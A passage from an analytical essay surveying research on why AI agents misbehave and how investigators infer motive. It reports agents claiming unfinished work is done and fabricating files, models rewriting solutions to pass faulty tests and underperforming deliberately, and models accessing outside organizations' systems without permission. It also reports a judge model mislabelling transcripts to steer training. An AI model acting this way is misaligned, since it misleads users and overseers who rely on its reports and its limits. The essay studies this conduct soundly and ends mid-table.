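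The finding is good evidence that training origin affects more than behaviour. Two models can both defer to users but differ in how readily they can describe doing so. The finding doesn't show that the models have different motives. A document-trained model could be acting out a character it has read about, while a demonstration-trained model could be following a reflex, but the investigations tested only whether the agent could identify the behaviour. To find out whether the two models defer for different reasons, researchers would need to run tests such as changing the audience or the expected result of agreeing.

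The finding may not apply to ordinary assistants. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour in deliberately and narrowly, which may make it easier to find than one that emerges gradually from broad training. An assistant that learned to flatter from human ratings probably resembles a demonstration-trained model more than a document-trained one, so if it didn't mention wanting approval, that would be only weak evidence that it doesn't want it. An assistant that says it flatters to win approval may just be repeating a common explanation, since its pretraining data probably included a good deal about sycophantic chatbots.

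## How do investigators find the motive when an agent cuts corners?

An assistant can also flatter its own work. This matters most for agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other tools, then report what they did. A user who can't check every step relies on that report, much as the author of the weak argument relies on the assistant's comments.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay Ryan Greenblatt published in April 2026, describes agents whose reports made their work sound much better than it was. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large projects with loosely specified goals. The agents regularly skipped parts of a project and then announced that they had finished, sometimes with long lists of achievements and check marks. When he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", they typically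 admitted at once that they hadn't.

In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to an "async" design, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it had not.

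The quick admission rules out the simplest kind of incompetence, an inability to tell that the work is incomplete. It is weaker evidence about what the agent was aiming at when it wrote the report, because the question may have prompted the agent to check its work for the first time, just as a writer may spot a typo only when asked to look for one. Greenblatt also thinks it unclear whether the agent had this knowledge readily available before he asked.

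### A drive to look successful

Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". Across many kinds of task, the agent tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He thinks the main cause is poor grading during reinforcement learning on work that is hard to check. Suppose two agents each complete eight parts of a ten-part project. One reports that it failed at the remaining two, and the other doesn't mention them. A grader that notices only the admitted failures will give the silent agent a higher score, so training will reinforce silence. This would fit his observation that agents tended to skip the trickier parts, where it was hard to see whether they had finished.

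*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, similarly conjectures that training that rewards only the final answer causes the shortcuts. Such a reward favours guessing, as most benchmark scores do, and doesn't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by trial and error. The paper doesn't claim to have shown this causal link, and suggests a controlled training experiment to test it.

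Greenblatt suspects that much, perhaps most, of the behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, together with "subconscious" habits and motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the agents have a single, coherent goal of looking successful. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. But when he required an agent to write that it had completed a checklist before stopping, it sometimes wrote this without having completed it. Agents also cited time constraints that didn't exist. When questioned about this, one said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives that explanation little weight, because Opus 4.5 probably has no better access to its own reasons than another AI reading the same transcript.

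He is also unsure how much of the behaviour is misalignment and how much is lack of ability. Several of his observations fit both:

| What the agent did | Explanation by a drive to look successful | Explanation by lack of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed a task's difficult constraints | It got away with this in training, so it didn't check whether the change was acceptable | It didn't understand the constraints |
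| Rarely tested a whole program from end to end | Failed tests had tended to bring low rewards | It had poor judgement about how to test software |
| Displayed a badly flawed dataset without comment, then identified the flaw when asked about problems | It had learned to play down problems | It didn't notice flaws unless told to look for them |

His evidence is his own impressions as an experienced user, and he says he uses the models in an unusual way. He often gives them tasks at the limit of their abilities and leaves them to work alone for long periods, which probably makes these problems more common.

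### How often do agents misreport their work?

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a few months earlier, supports part of this account. It tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as requested, usually because a tool was broken or a file was missing. An honest agent would have reported the problem.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate |
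|---|---|---|
| It couldn't open the file | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 76.4% |
| It couldn't open the file, but a similarly named one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| It had no tool for downloading the file | Didn't report the failure | 72.1% |
| Same obstacle | Created a fake file, with no hint that it was fake | 22.3% |
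| The file didn't exist online | Didn't report the failure | 60.7% |
| Same obstacle | Created a fake file, with no hint that it was fake | 45.0% |

The logs often showed that the agents lacked the information. One agent recorded "Dose found: None" for a medicine and then stated a specific dose anyway. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but they define it as a report that makes the task look more successful than the agent's recorded actions show. An agent could produce such a report without aiming to mislead. The researchers' explanation is that training emphasizes answers that look helpful and complete, while a tool's error message is a weak signal that an agent may treat as a minor glitch.

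Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus behaved. Many tasks required an answer in a set format, such as one of several options. Removing this requirement cut the rate at which the model failed to report problems from 87.5% to 47.5%. In another comparison, telling it not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the rate of misleading answers from 63.8% to 25.0%. The model could therefore often report the failure. But part of the original problem may have been obedience, since an agent told to reply with a single letter has no room to mention a broken tool.

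Newer models still misreport their work, though how often varies widely. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools, but one added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to mislead or a conflict between goals. In one example of pressure, an editor warns that missing the deadline will mean failure and possible replacement. The table gives the share of runs that a judge model classified as deceptive, first without the addition and then with it.

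| Model | Reporting the results of tools | Programming | Long tasks with changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → over 99% |

Opus 5's 58% misreporting rate on long tasks without added pressure fits Greenblatt's experience with earlier Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely misreported such tasks without an inducement, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for its misreporting under pressure. The increase under pressure doesn't identify the motive, though. A threat of replacement gives an agent a reason to look successful. But in one example of conflict, a department demands that the agent preserve the original conclusion of a claim assessment without reopening the review, and the agent might take this as an instruction to mislead.

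An agent can also cut a corner without hiding it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents worked on programming problems in which one test contradicted the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test, and it never explained the conflict. For a search problem, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the test, then reported that all the tests had passed. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs, but in 70 of those it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. An agent that only wanted to look successful would have little reason to do that. Both models had almost always rejected shortcuts when asked about written dilemmas, so those answers were a poor guide to their behavior.

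### From behaviour to motive

Finding out why an agent did something takes a different kind of study. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, set out a method for this, which the investigators first called model incrimination and now call model forensics. It has three main parts:

1. Read many transcripts, including the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and list possible motives.
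2. Work out what each motive predicts, change the prompt or the environment, and run the task many times to see whether the behaviour changes.
3. Look for agreement between methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, because nobody knows the true answer.

In one case, DeepSeek R1 took a simple math test and found a note supposedly left by an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the earlier copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers later asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it said no in 46.9% of runs.

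R1's reasoning often mentioned that it was the same model as the author of the note and should act consistently with it, which suggested a motive other than the obvious one, opposition to weapons. When the researchers changed the note's author to a whistleblowing developer, the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 7.4%. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so the drop does not seem to come from R1 trusting a copy of itself more than a stranger. The researchers also repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier copy as R1 was reasoning and let it continue without them, which cut the original rate to 33.0%. Both tests indicate that consistency with the earlier copy mattered, but much of the concealment remained without those sentences.

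*Model Incrimination*, which the investigators presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the approach to six environments. It concludes that cheating for reward is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. It also concludes that reading a model's reasoning and changing its environment are simple but highly effective methods.

### The case of the blocked commit

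The investigators' best example of cutting corners involves Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* outlines the case. A user asked Kimi to improve type checking in a software library. A type checker looks for mistakes such as adding a number to a name. Kimi had to set up the checker to run before every commit (a saved change to the code), then add a small marker file and commit it.

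The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's own commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", along with arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

#### Was it laziness?

If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have bypassed the check less often when there was less to fix. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the bypass rate fell smoothly, as predicted.

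This result alone doesn't establish laziness, because a conscientious programmer might also assume that someone who asked for one small file didn't want hundreds of repairs. That assumption would become less plausible as the number of errors fell. The investigators therefore described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what should be done. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did.

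The third-person test shows that Kimi could recognize what the user wanted, but it is less clear that Kimi recognized this while it was working. In another environment, Singh and colleagues asked the same model to find a secret number from hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The program that gave the hints revealed which file contained the number, and Kimi read the file in 76.8% of runs. When asked afterwards whether this had been a legitimate solution, Kimi said yes about 80% of the time. When the researchers asked about the same conduct in the third person, it never said yes. They interpret the difference as a degree of rationalization during the task. Kimi may have rationalized bypassing the check in the same way.

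#### Was it hiding anything?

The investigators reserve the word "misalignment" for cases where a model knowingly goes against what the user intends. To look for signs of this, they let Kimi choose the scope of a review of its work. Only a broad review would find the workaround. If Kimi knew that the user would object, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after bypassing the check than after fixing all the errors, but the investigators never saw this.

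The investigators concluded that Kimi's laziness was real, but they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test or been confused by the choice of reviews. It might also have known the user would object but been unwilling to cover up what it had done.

The absence of a cover-up is stronger evidence that Kimi didn't know it was defying the user if a model that knew would have been likely to attempt one. Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% chance that Kimi knew, and assumes that a model that didn't know would never attempt a cover-up. If a model that knew would attempt one 95% of the time, its absence lowers the chance to 0.015/(0.015 + 0.70), or about 2%. If such a model would attempt one only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.70), or about 20%. Nobody knows which rate is closer for Kimi,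 and the test would be much more informative if researchers had first tried it on a model they had trained to conceal its shortcuts.

### Alarming behaviour with a harmless motive

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which investigators found a benign explanation for worrying behaviour. In several of them, the explanation was something the model had probably learned in training.

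Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 had made up web search results. Testers had planted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real results, so the model seemed to be deceiving users to protect its developer. A closer look showed that it had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads. Anthropic had trained the model to ignore such attacks. The model still gave the user false results, but it did so by misapplying a useful defence.

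A second DeepSeek R1 case looked like self-preservation. The model read a document saying that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, its developers would make it unlearn its abilities instead of deploying it. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, but its reasoning showed much confusion about whether the developers wanted a low score. When Singh and colleagues rewrote the materials to make clear that nobody was asking for one, the rate fell to 4.2%. In one rewrite, the consequences still applied but the developers had not meant the model to see them, so a model trying to save itself would still have had a reason to fail. The investigators suggest that documents in training environments are usually relevant to the task, so a model could learn to treat any surprising document as an instruction. They got similar results with OpenAI's o3 but are less confident about its motive because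 they couldn't read its full reasoning.

Some of the ten explanations are less secure than others. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5 better at mathematics in general, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They concluded that it had been using poor judgement rather than cheating for reward, but a model that was cheating might also stop if someone kept asking about it.

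### Why motives are hard to establish

Since many motives can lead to the same action, investigators also look at a model's stated reasons, but these can be misleading. Singh and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The model found that the company's main client was using the product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar, and in 65% of runs it added a warning to the email. When the researchers required it to justify its edits, its justifications cited protecting investors in every case and complying with the law in 97%, but ethical concerns in only 84%. Yet removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate of warnings to 35%, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced.

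The reasoning a model writes as it works isn't necessarily reliable either. Anthropic investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If it sincerely believed this, it made a terrible mistake. But Anthropic's diagnosis also includes recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task, and a reckless agent might too readily believe whatever lets it continue.

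Counterfactual tests can also mislead because one motive can hide another, as it did with the investment email. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed the rate of warnings at first (65% to 59%). After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Someone who had tested only the country would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

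Finding the motive is especially difficult in long tasks, because changing one step can change everything that follows. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a study of agents that choose nonexistent items on web pages, argues that clean comparisons are rarely possible in realistic settings. When the researchers removed a valid action that an agent had chosen, its behaviour diverged from the original run within one step.

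#### Can investigators read the motive from inside?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that interpret a model's activations can get around these problems. They used CHIVE, an automated system that finds surprising behaviour in large numbers of transcripts and runs 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments on each case.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It said randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returned numbers from 2 to 11. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30, so the names had evidently misled the model.

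The researchers then gave another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the chance that the change would affect the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools for reading activations. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions compared with using the transcript alone. The result was similar for two target models and with predictors from three companies.

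The tools usually picked up the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but hardly ever connected the two. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output only 0.6% of the time.

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety. Anthropic's system cards have included findings about motive, such as that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on tools like those they tested as suggestive until someone tests the claims with an experiment. They also note that most of their cases were simple mistakes or odd choices, and that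 the tools might work better on sophisticated behaviour such as fooling a grader. They did not test methods that change activations, such as steering.

Activation-reading tools can still provide useful leads. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. A natural-language autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This clue about the model's thinking led the researchers to the behaviour's training origin, which was faulty data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

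### Is it a mistake to look for human motives?

Words such as "laziness" and "deception" come from descriptions of people. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies that apply such words to AI make claims their evidence doesn't support. They accept human terms but think different claims need different evidence. Showing that a model's reports are false supports a claim about its behaviour. Claiming that the model intended to deceive, or that a particular internal process caused the reports, requires much more evidence.

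The paper gives four possible explanations for the same suspicious behaviour: the model may be following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, applying a rule of thumb that training rewarded, such as "finish the task", or pursuing a real internal goal. Researchers often don't run the control experiments needed to tell these apart. For example, one study reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which suggested self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

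Gupta and colleagues also found problems with how studies measure behaviour. When they rescored the same set of replies with different judge models and cutoffs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found that 18% of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench, whose developers reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. *DecepEval* calls for some caution too. Its judge agreed with people 97% of the time on a sample of 100 cases, but agreement can't show that the tasks distinguish deception from obedience. *DecepEval* does at least give the agent the relevant facts and compare paired versions of each task.

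*If we had a misalignment warning shot* doesn't respond to this paper directly, but it tries to address the same concern by defining motives broadly, without assuming a humanlike mind. Its ten benign explanations also support the critics' point that alarming behaviour often has an ordinary cause. Like the critics, it calls for control experiments and more than one kind of evidence.

By the critics' standard, the Kimi case supports only the claim that the model takes shortcuts more often when the honest route requires more work. "Laziness" is a fair name for that pattern, but the experiments don't show whether Kimi was trying to save effort or applying a rule of thumb that training had rewarded, such as "finish the task by the shortest route". Greenblatt describes apparent-success-seeking as mostly a mixture of habits, which is consistent with both explanations.

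The investigators think that single transcripts may never settle whether apparent-success-seeking is misalignment or lack of ability, and that the question may not have a definite answer for one transcript. They propose measuring how the behaviour varies with the difficulty of the task, the amount of oversight and what the model stands to gain. They have already seen one such pattern in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often cheated flagrantly at puzzles and was very hard to stop by prompting. When they made it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. Neither a lack of skill at puzzles nor a habit of cheating regardless of who else was playing would explain that change.

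## Why do different definitions give the same failure different verdicts?

People have defined misalignment to work out which safety measures a system needs, to trace a fault back to training, or to find out whether a particular model meant harm. A definition that suits one of these purposes can give odd results when used for another. This is particularly true for flattery, because its training origin is partly known but its motive is mostly unknown.

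### Google DeepMind's "intrinsic reasons"

Google DeepMind's definition comes from a plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group the risks into four areas that need different countermeasures:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
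- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from many people, organizations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

The researchers use "knowingly" much more broadly than its usual sense, which implies awareness. In their full definition, a system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process or both. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe to read it from the model's activations, even if the system cannot put it into words. The paper compares such factors to a person's unconscious biases.

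An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. In the paper's example, an AI tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, which the AI doesn't know. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the AI didn't have.

The researchers divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as faulty data or rewards, and flawed cognition, such as false beliefs or unwanted goals, that has other causes. They give sycophancy as one example of misalignment and illustrate it with the experiment by Sharma and colleagues on arguments that users said they liked or disliked. The incorrect input might be better feedback from raters for replies that matched their own views. The flawed cognition might be that part of the model infers the user's opinion, which then influences the evaluation without any check on whether the argument is correct. Either would make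 harmful flattery a case of misalignment.

This definition doesn't require a motive. In another of the paper's examples, a system rejects too many loan applications from minority groups because part of it responds to an applicant's group, but it needn't be trying to do anything to those groups. In a third, training rewards a trading AI for undetected fraud, and the AI comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. It is still misaligned under this definition. An assistant that flatters because training wrongly taught it that users want encouragement is also misaligned, though Christiano would call it aligned but mistaken.

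The researchers define misalignment this broadly for a practical reason. They want overseers to know everything a system "knew" when it produced an output, including rules of thumb from training, and to approve only good outputs. Overseers who did this perfectly would rule out misalignment by examining the system alone. Examining the system would not reveal that the user was at a funeral, so mistakes need other remedies, such as more capable systems, automatic checks on actions and gradual release.

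The line between misalignment and mistakes is less clear when a system lacks a skill rather than a fact. The paper's real-world example of a mistake is an AI that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. The AI had the text but lacked the ability to recognize its sarcasm. If a probe could have detected the sarcasm in the model's activations, the same advice would seem to have an intrinsic reason.

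A model that never carries a digit when adding raises a similar problem. A probe might predict exactly which sums it will get wrong, and the model's designers wouldn't endorse the habit. Read literally, the definition from Shah and colleagues therefore counts those wrong sums as misaligned if they cause harm. But they also attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, which suggests they would call the wrong sums mistakes.

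### "Knew it violated user intent, but proceeded"

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses DeepMind's terminology with narrower wording. It calls a bad action misalignment if the AI "knew it violated user intent, but proceeded anyways", and a mistake if the AI caused harm without realizing it. It doesn't extend "knew" to cover the training process or whatever a probe might find, and it refers to the user's intent, where DeepMind refers to the developer's. Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's paper, contributed some of the essay's content, so the narrower wording probably reflects a different purpose rather than a disagreement.

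The essay is about how to respond to a particular incident. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused and trying to make the program faster, in which case a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. A model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter. If training had taught the confused model to delete anything that slows a program down, both models could be misaligned in DeepMind's sense, so the label wouldn't help the company decide whether the filter was enough.

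The same difference affects an assistant that praises weak arguments purely out of habit, because words like "I really like" trigger a compliment. That link is inside the model and the developer wouldn't endorse it, so the praise is misaligned in DeepMind's sense if it does harm. Under the narrower wording, the verdict also depends on whether the assistant knew, as it replied, that the user wanted an honest assessment. If it didn't, the praise was a mistake. If it did and the habit prevailed anyway, the assistant proceeded knowingly, even though it wasn't trying to please anyone.

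The essay also describes a genuinely misaligned model as one that caused harm intentionally, a stricter requirement than knowledge. Bob knew that burning down his garage would destroy Alice's car, but he didn't intend to destroy it. Likewise, an assistant that knew the user wanted criticism but gave praise out of habit would meet the knowledge requirement but not the intention requirement.

The two definitions can give different verdicts on Kimi K2 Thinking's bypassed check. *Model Incrimination* describes a disposition to avoid effort, which is an intrinsic reason that Kimi's developer presumably wouldn't endorse. If the shortcut did harm, this supports calling it misalignment under DeepMind's definition. The verdict stays open under the investigators' own definition, because they couldn't establish whether Kimi knew it was defying the user.

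### Sorting failures by loss function

Another approach sorts failures by their origin in training, regardless of motive. A loss function is the quantity that training adjusts a model to reduce. The 2026 post *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* argues that each type of loss function used on language models leads to its own kind of bad behaviour.

| What training favours | Training stage | "Flavor" of misalignment | Example |
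|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Pretraining and imitation of example replies | "Seven deadly sins": any human vice | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Preference training | "Glazing": sycophancy | GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Reinforcement learning with a verifier | "Literal genie": ruthless pursuit of whatever passes | OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
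| Another model's approval | Reinforcement learning with a judge model | "Trickster": lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | The exaggerated progress reports that Greenblatt described |

The post distinguishes the last two rows by what the grader can understand. An automatic check accepts anything that passes it. A judge model interprets instructions roughly as people mean them, so it doesn't encourage literal-minded behaviour. But the judge can make mistakes on hard tasks, and the model in training gradually learns to exploit those mistakes. This is close to Greenblatt's own explanation.

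According to a footnote, "alignment" in the post refers to behaviour, not to "the secret deep motivations" behind it, if these exist at all. This is easy to forget because tricksters and genies are characters with aims. In this scheme, praise for a weak argument is "glazing" whether the assistant wanted approval, thought the user needed encouragement or acted from habit.

Readers raised several objections in the comments:

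- One argued that imitation may explain the type of bad behaviour that Sydney showed, but not why Sydney showed so much more of it than other models of the time.
- Another suggested that there are really only two kinds of failure. Imitation goes wrong through misgeneralization, while the other three methods go wrong mainly because the reward is faulty.
- Some asked about distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's outputs. A model could copy "literal genie" behaviour this way, even though its own loss function only rewarded imitation.
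- A reader thought that "human approval" combined too many things, because raters respond to warmth, honesty, safety and tone all at once.

The last of these readers also claimed that any training with current human feedback methods makes sycophancy worse, citing Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia. Their results don't support such a strong claim, because sycophancy fell on prompts where the reward favoured correction.

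The objection about distillation matters most for flattery, since the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied already had most of their sycophancy by the end of the imitation stage. If they copied it from models that had learned it in preference training, the last loss function applied to them would be a poor guide to its source. Human and machine approval are also hard to separate, since people can grade with detailed rubrics and judge models can imitate users' tastes. The four rows are therefore more useful as a list of possible causes than as a way to identify the actual one. According to the post, developers mix these methods, and one model may show different flavors in different contexts.

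### How Anthropic and OpenAI classify such failures

In its reports, Anthropic groups many failures under alignment without first establishing a motive. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card includes sycophancy and hallucination (confident falsehoods) in its alignment assessment summary. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it counted cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, whereas DeepMind would put such cases mainly under misuse.

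In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call a model's cooperation with a harmful request "harmful compliance". They reserve "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. In both cases they then ask whether the model recognized the problem, because a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and goes ahead.

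In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 removed the record of the payment. In another, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The researchers judge both runs by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Helping to hide the payment broke a rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, and warning the investors broke a rule against pursuing additional goals, such as enforcing the law. The rules call for a refusal in this situation, so a reader of the transcripts can identify both violations without knowing exactly why the model acted.

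When an assistant flatters a user who hopes for praise, the failure resembles harmful compliance. If the user asked for criticism and the assistant flatters them to win their approval, the failure is closer to agentic misalignment. The transcript alone may not show which of these happened.

Lynch and colleagues have better evidence of motive in another case where judge models gave undeserved good verdicts. They asked the judges whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. That model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to discourage such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "compliant" in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would discourage them instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. A simple habit of leniency would not produce such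 a large difference. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, so these rates don't show how often judges mislabel ordinary transcripts.

#### An incident that Anthropic reclassified

In 2026, Anthropic changed its verdict on incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. In its first report, in July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: recklessness and "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

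Investigators of the Claude Mythos 5 incident showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn this conclusion about only 1%. It was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the situation stopped it. The investigators found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware that it was reasoning misleadingly. They also looked for a training origin but found no definitive root cause.

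Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned without establishing that the model meant to do harm or that its training target was faulty. That label is compatible with DeepMind's definition, since a bias in the model's own reasoning is an intrinsic reason for the behaviour. But the behaviour doesn't clearly meet the "knew and proceeded" standard.

Claude Opus 4.7 differs because it recognized that its target was a real company. When investigators paused the transcript and asked whether it had permission to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate of actions against the target from about 69% to 23%, while adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. If the model sincerely thought it had permission, it didn't knowingly defy anyone. But it almost never checked, which is why Anthropic calls its conduct reckless.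 Recklessness falls between knowing defiance and an honest mistake, so it doesn't fit well in a scheme with only those two categories.

### Five failures under four tests

The table below applies four tests to failures discussed so far. "Training target" means the ratings or the reward, not the written instructions behind them. The table assumes that each failure did some harm and that the developer wanted honest, complete work. A question mark means the verdict depends on facts nobody has established.

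| Failure | Fault in the training target | Contrary motive | DeepMind's intrinsic reasons | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a weak argument | **?** Often likely, because some raters and reward models prefer agreement | **?** The assistant may have sought approval, meant to encourage or acted from habit | Misaligned: it learned to let the user's opinion affect its evaluation | **?** Misaligned if it could find the flaw and tell that the user wanted to hear about it |
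| Confident guess at a birthday | **?** Likely, because common scoring methods favour guesses over "I don't know" | **?** It may have aimed to score well or just continued a pattern | Misaligned in sounding certain; not knowing the date is a mistake | **?** Misaligned if it could tell that it was unsure |
| Unfinished work reported as done | **?** Plausible, because graders that miss omissions reward silence | **?** The agent may have wanted to look successful or never checked its work | Misaligned: it learned to make work look complete | Misaligned: agents usually admit the truth when asked, and users plainly want it |
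| Bypassed check | **?** Nobody has traced the habit to a reward | **?** Kimi took the easier course, but may not have known that the user would object | Misaligned: it has a disposition to avoid effort | Misaligned: it usually didn't bypass the check, and it recognized the right course when asked in the third person |
| Joke at a funeral | No fault: such a joke is normally fine | None: the AI had no reason to expect the joke to hurt | Mistake: the harm depended on a fact that the AI didn't have | Not shown to be misaligned: it couldn't tell that this user wouldn't want a joke |

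The verdict on the funeral joke depends on what the user had said. If the user had asked earlier in the conversation what to wear to the burial that morning, the AI would have had the fact it needed. If it was also capable of making the connection, it would be misaligned under the capability test and probably under DeepMind's definition.

Investigators can apply DeepMind's definition to the learned failures without settling their motives. This is useful for planning safety measures, because a harmful disposition needs attention whether or not there is an aim behind it. But an assistant that praises by reflex and an agent that deliberately hides unfinished work get much the same verdict, which is a drawback when predicting what either will do next.

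The verdict also depends on what the developer is assumed to want. If a company deliberately trains its assistant to flatter because flattered customers come back, the designers endorse the reason for the flattery, so it isn't misaligned under DeepMind's definition. A user who asked for criticism could still say that the assistant knowingly went against their intent.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

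A disagreement between two people about a failure is about facts if they would give the same verdict after seeing a complete record of the model's training and the results of any experiment they liked. Otherwise, it is about what "misaligned" means or whose wishes should count.

One disagreement about OpenAI's o3 is mostly about facts, not definitions. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion about what users wanted almost entirely explained why DeepSeek R1 and o3 deliberately did badly on a test. A researcher involved in an earlier study of o3 strongly disagreed, saying that the earlier study had included more detailed experiments, some of which tested whether the model was sensitive to the consequences of its score. Both sides could accept the same definition of confusion and still need better experiments to decide how much it explains.

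An invented example shows how people can agree on every fact and still report very different results. Suppose investigators know exactly what happened in 100 replies that praised weak arguments, and that all 100 did harm:

| What happened | Replies |
|---|---|
| The assistant praised from habit and could not have found the flaw, even with help | 10 |
| It could have found the flaw and worked out what the user wanted, but praised from habit without registering either | 50 |
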